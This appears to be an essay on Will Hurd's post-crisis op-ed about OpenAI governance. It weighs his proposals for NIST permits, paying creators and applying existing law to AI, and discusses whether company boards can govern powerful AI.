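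Hurd expected AGI to be indistinguishable from human thinking and to help with problems such as climate change and disease. He wrote that without controls, it could have consequences as irreversible as those of nuclear war. The Hill did not report what in the briefing alarmed him, so the story is better evidence of his alarm than of any danger in GPT-4. The public has since used GPT-4 without a disaster of the kind he described, though Hurd had called the model only a first step.

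He then wrote about Altman's firing and return, saying that the governance of this technology "can't be left to the whims of a few people". He may have meant the four directors who fired Altman, or the executives and investors who got him back. According to the description of the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI*, he also warned about "a few Silicon Valley players", which could also cover both groups.

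"Whims" is a harsh word for what the directors did, because they had been talking about Altman in secret for months and did not act on impulse. But the process was hurried at the end, and very few people took part. The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article reports that the four voted in a 15-minute video call on 16 November, the day before they told Altman.

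Hurd made three proposals in the op-ed:

- AI should be accountable to existing laws.
- Developers should pay creators whose work they use to train AI.
- Developers of powerful AI should need a permit from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before releasing it.

NIST is a US government agency that mostly writes technical standards and guidance, which companies generally follow by choice. Congress would have to give NIST the power to refuse a permit.

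Only the permit really addresses the fear Hurd started with. Courts usually apply existing law after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Paying writers and artists may be fair, but it would not change who decides whether a dangerous system is released.

### What he had proposed before the crisis

Hurd was already worried about AI while campaigning. Valley News (2023) reported that he told an audience at Dartmouth College in July 2023, "We should be afraid of this," before adding that AI was going to be a tool, like the internet. He also said regulation was needed.

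In an August television interview, PBS's *Will Hurd* (2023), he said Congress should state in law that AI must follow existing rules on civil rights and civil liberties, because people otherwise argue that a law does not cover AI unless it mentions AI. He thought Congress had made this mistake with social media, which the Communications Decency Act largely shields from liability for what users post. He also wanted very powerful AI systems to have a certificate or permit before the public could use them.

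Hurd's campaign published a full plan, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 September. It contained all three of the op-ed's proposals. Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* (2023) noted that even candidates with technology industry backgrounds had so far avoided specifics on AI.

| Proposal | PBS interview, August 2023 | Hurd's campaign plan, September 2023 | Op-ed, January 2024, from The Hill |
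|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | AI must follow it | AI must follow it, with no special exemptions from liability | AI must be accountable to it |
| Payment to creators | Not raised | When AI-generated content uses their work | When developers train AI on their work |
| Permit | Certificate or permit before public release | Permit for powerful models; names no agency | Permit from NIST before release |

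The wording of Hurd's permit proposal barely changed between the campaign plan and the op-ed. Both compare a powerful AI model to a nuclear power plant and a parking lot, since a company needs a permit to build either. The campaign plan says permits would ensure that AI meets "safe, reliable standards", while the op-ed says "safe, reliable and agreed upon standards".

The plan does not define a powerful model. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* (2023) described the permit as covering the use of such models in selected fields, but the plan has no such limit.

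Hurd therefore already had his policy before the firing, which gave him a new argument for it and a much larger audience than he had as a candidate polling at 1% or less. The op-ed also added the choice of NIST and an emphasis on AGI, which the campaign plan does not mention. The plan was mainly about what Hurd called a technology Cold War with China. It also called for strict controls on AI exports, more AI in the military and on the border, and coding lessons in middle school.

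### What he has said since

Hurd has not turned against OpenAI or Altman. In *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, an undated Harvard Political Review interview from after his campaign, he said that he and Altman had been friends when he joined the board, and he called OpenAI's staff "really thoughtful, smart people". He compared AGI to nuclear fission, which can provide clean energy or destroy the world. The published interview does not discuss the firing.

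Hurd says in the interview that he left Congress and joined OpenAI's board in November 2022, but both happened in 2021, so the interview is a better source for his opinions than for dates.

No comments by Hurd from 2025 or 2026 about the firing have surfaced. In May 2025 he appeared on a podcast, Coffee with Ken's *American Reboot* (2025), as chief strategy officer of Chaos Industries, a defence technology company. According to the podcast's summary, he discussed how America can lead on AI responsibly without stifling innovation. The summary does not mention the crisis at OpenAI.

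### Does the failed firing show that boards cannot govern AI?

Hurd treated the crisis as evidence that company insiders should not govern AGI alone. The crisis could instead show that this particular board was too weak or too small.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it could not run an AI company without the people who build the AI. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The New York Times concluded from the crisis that Silicon Valley's elite and wealthy corporate interests had the upper hand in AI's future. The directors still won some concessions before they gave in. Altman came back without his board seat and agreed to an independent investigation.

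The crisis only partly fits Hurd's complaint about "a few people". Four directors made the decision, but hundreds of employees, a giant company and a group of investors helped undo it. The bigger problem was that none of them answered to the public.

On the day of the firing, SiliconANGLE (2023) described the board as relatively small and apparently lacking traditional corporate governance. But a board of nine would have faced the same staff and investors after firing Altman. Nine directors who choose their own successors are still only a few people, so filling Hurd's old seat would not have answered his objection.

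Hurd concluded that a company board is the wrong body to make the final decision. The November 2023 firing is not a good test of this view because, according to WilmerHale, the directors acted over lost trust, not product safety. It therefore did not show whether OpenAI's board could hold back a dangerous model against the company's wishes.

Some evidence has since emerged that it can. OpenAI restructured in 2025, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a safety committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring,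 accepts this as "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. But the public learned of the delays only through testimony in a lawsuit, so outsiders can hardly judge how strict the committee is.

Two of the directors who fired Altman came to agree with much of what Hurd wrote. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without proper regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). They had tried to use a board's powers and failed, so their view deserves weight. It also suits them, because it blames the system rather than their handling of the firing.

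Hurd's best argument for AI rules, which does not depend on the crisis, is that a board governs only its own company. If OpenAI's directors held back a dangerous model, a competitor could release a similar one. Hurd told the Harvard Political Review that OpenAI expected perhaps one or two potential competitors when ChatGPT came out, but that many more models had since appeared. He thought generative AI might become a commodity, like cloud computing. As more companies become able to build powerful models, people can rely less on any one company's board, however well it works.

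### The case against permits

The main objection to permits is that they would fix rules in place before anyone knows which rules are needed. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, made a broader version of this argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin. Ball takes seriously the possibility that AI far more capable than humans will arrive soon, but he considers most current proposals for governing it premature. He prefers private governance and several layers of technical defences to heavy regulation.

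Hurd's comparisons do not support his case on this point. City officials know what makes a parking lot safe, and nuclear regulators have decades of experience with reactors. An AI permit would need a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and experts would have to agree on it. Hurd alludes to this problem in the op-ed with the words "agreed upon" but does not solve it.

A slow permit process could also hold back American companies while foreign ones carry on. Hurd would find this objection hard to dismiss because he wrote in the op-ed that adversaries were moving ahead without ethical considerations. Those adversaries would not apply to NIST for permits.

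In response to concerns about delay, Hurd told the Harvard Political Review that the approval process should be quick and should begin when a company wants to introduce a model into society, not during training and development. This would leave researchers free to experiment.

But a permit required only at release would not cover a model that a company uses internally, or one that someone steals before release. GPT-4 was probably still unreleased when it alarmed Hurd, and under his plan OpenAI could have kept developing and using it without a permit. A quick review is also less likely to find a hidden danger.

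A better reply to Ball is that waiting has risks too. If a mistake with AGI could be as irreversible as nuclear war, the government cannot wait for a disaster to learn which rules it needs, and an imperfect test before release may be better than none. The disagreement over permits is largely about how bad the first serious mistake could be. Someone who expects AI's harms to be smaller and easier to repair has good reason to prefer liability law and later regulation.

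Critics could also suspect that permits would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for ‘harnessing’ AI* pointed out that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called for licensing. Altman wanted a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Fortune (2025). Hurd's permit would apply only to powerful models, which should spare most small companies, but a new competitor to OpenAI would still need one.

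Altman later changed his emphasis. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that in May 2025 he and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. This shift makes it harder to see licensing simply as something OpenAI wanted for its own benefit, though a company can come to see its interests differently when the political climate changes.

Giving the job to NIST could also create a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, tests advanced models from companies including OpenAI. In September 2026 its head, Paul Christiano, announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) that he would keep his government post and that this had raised questions about a conflict of interest. Christiano has long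 warned about losing control of AI, so he might well be a strict director. But under Hurd's plan, an official in his position could help decide whether a company he also oversees gets its permit.

Hurd's proposed permit had not become federal law by late 2026, although *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) described bipartisan efforts to regulate AI as intensifying across the country. The federal government has nevertheless blocked particular models. In June 2026, Fortune reported that US cybersecurity leaders were asking the White House to lift a ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.
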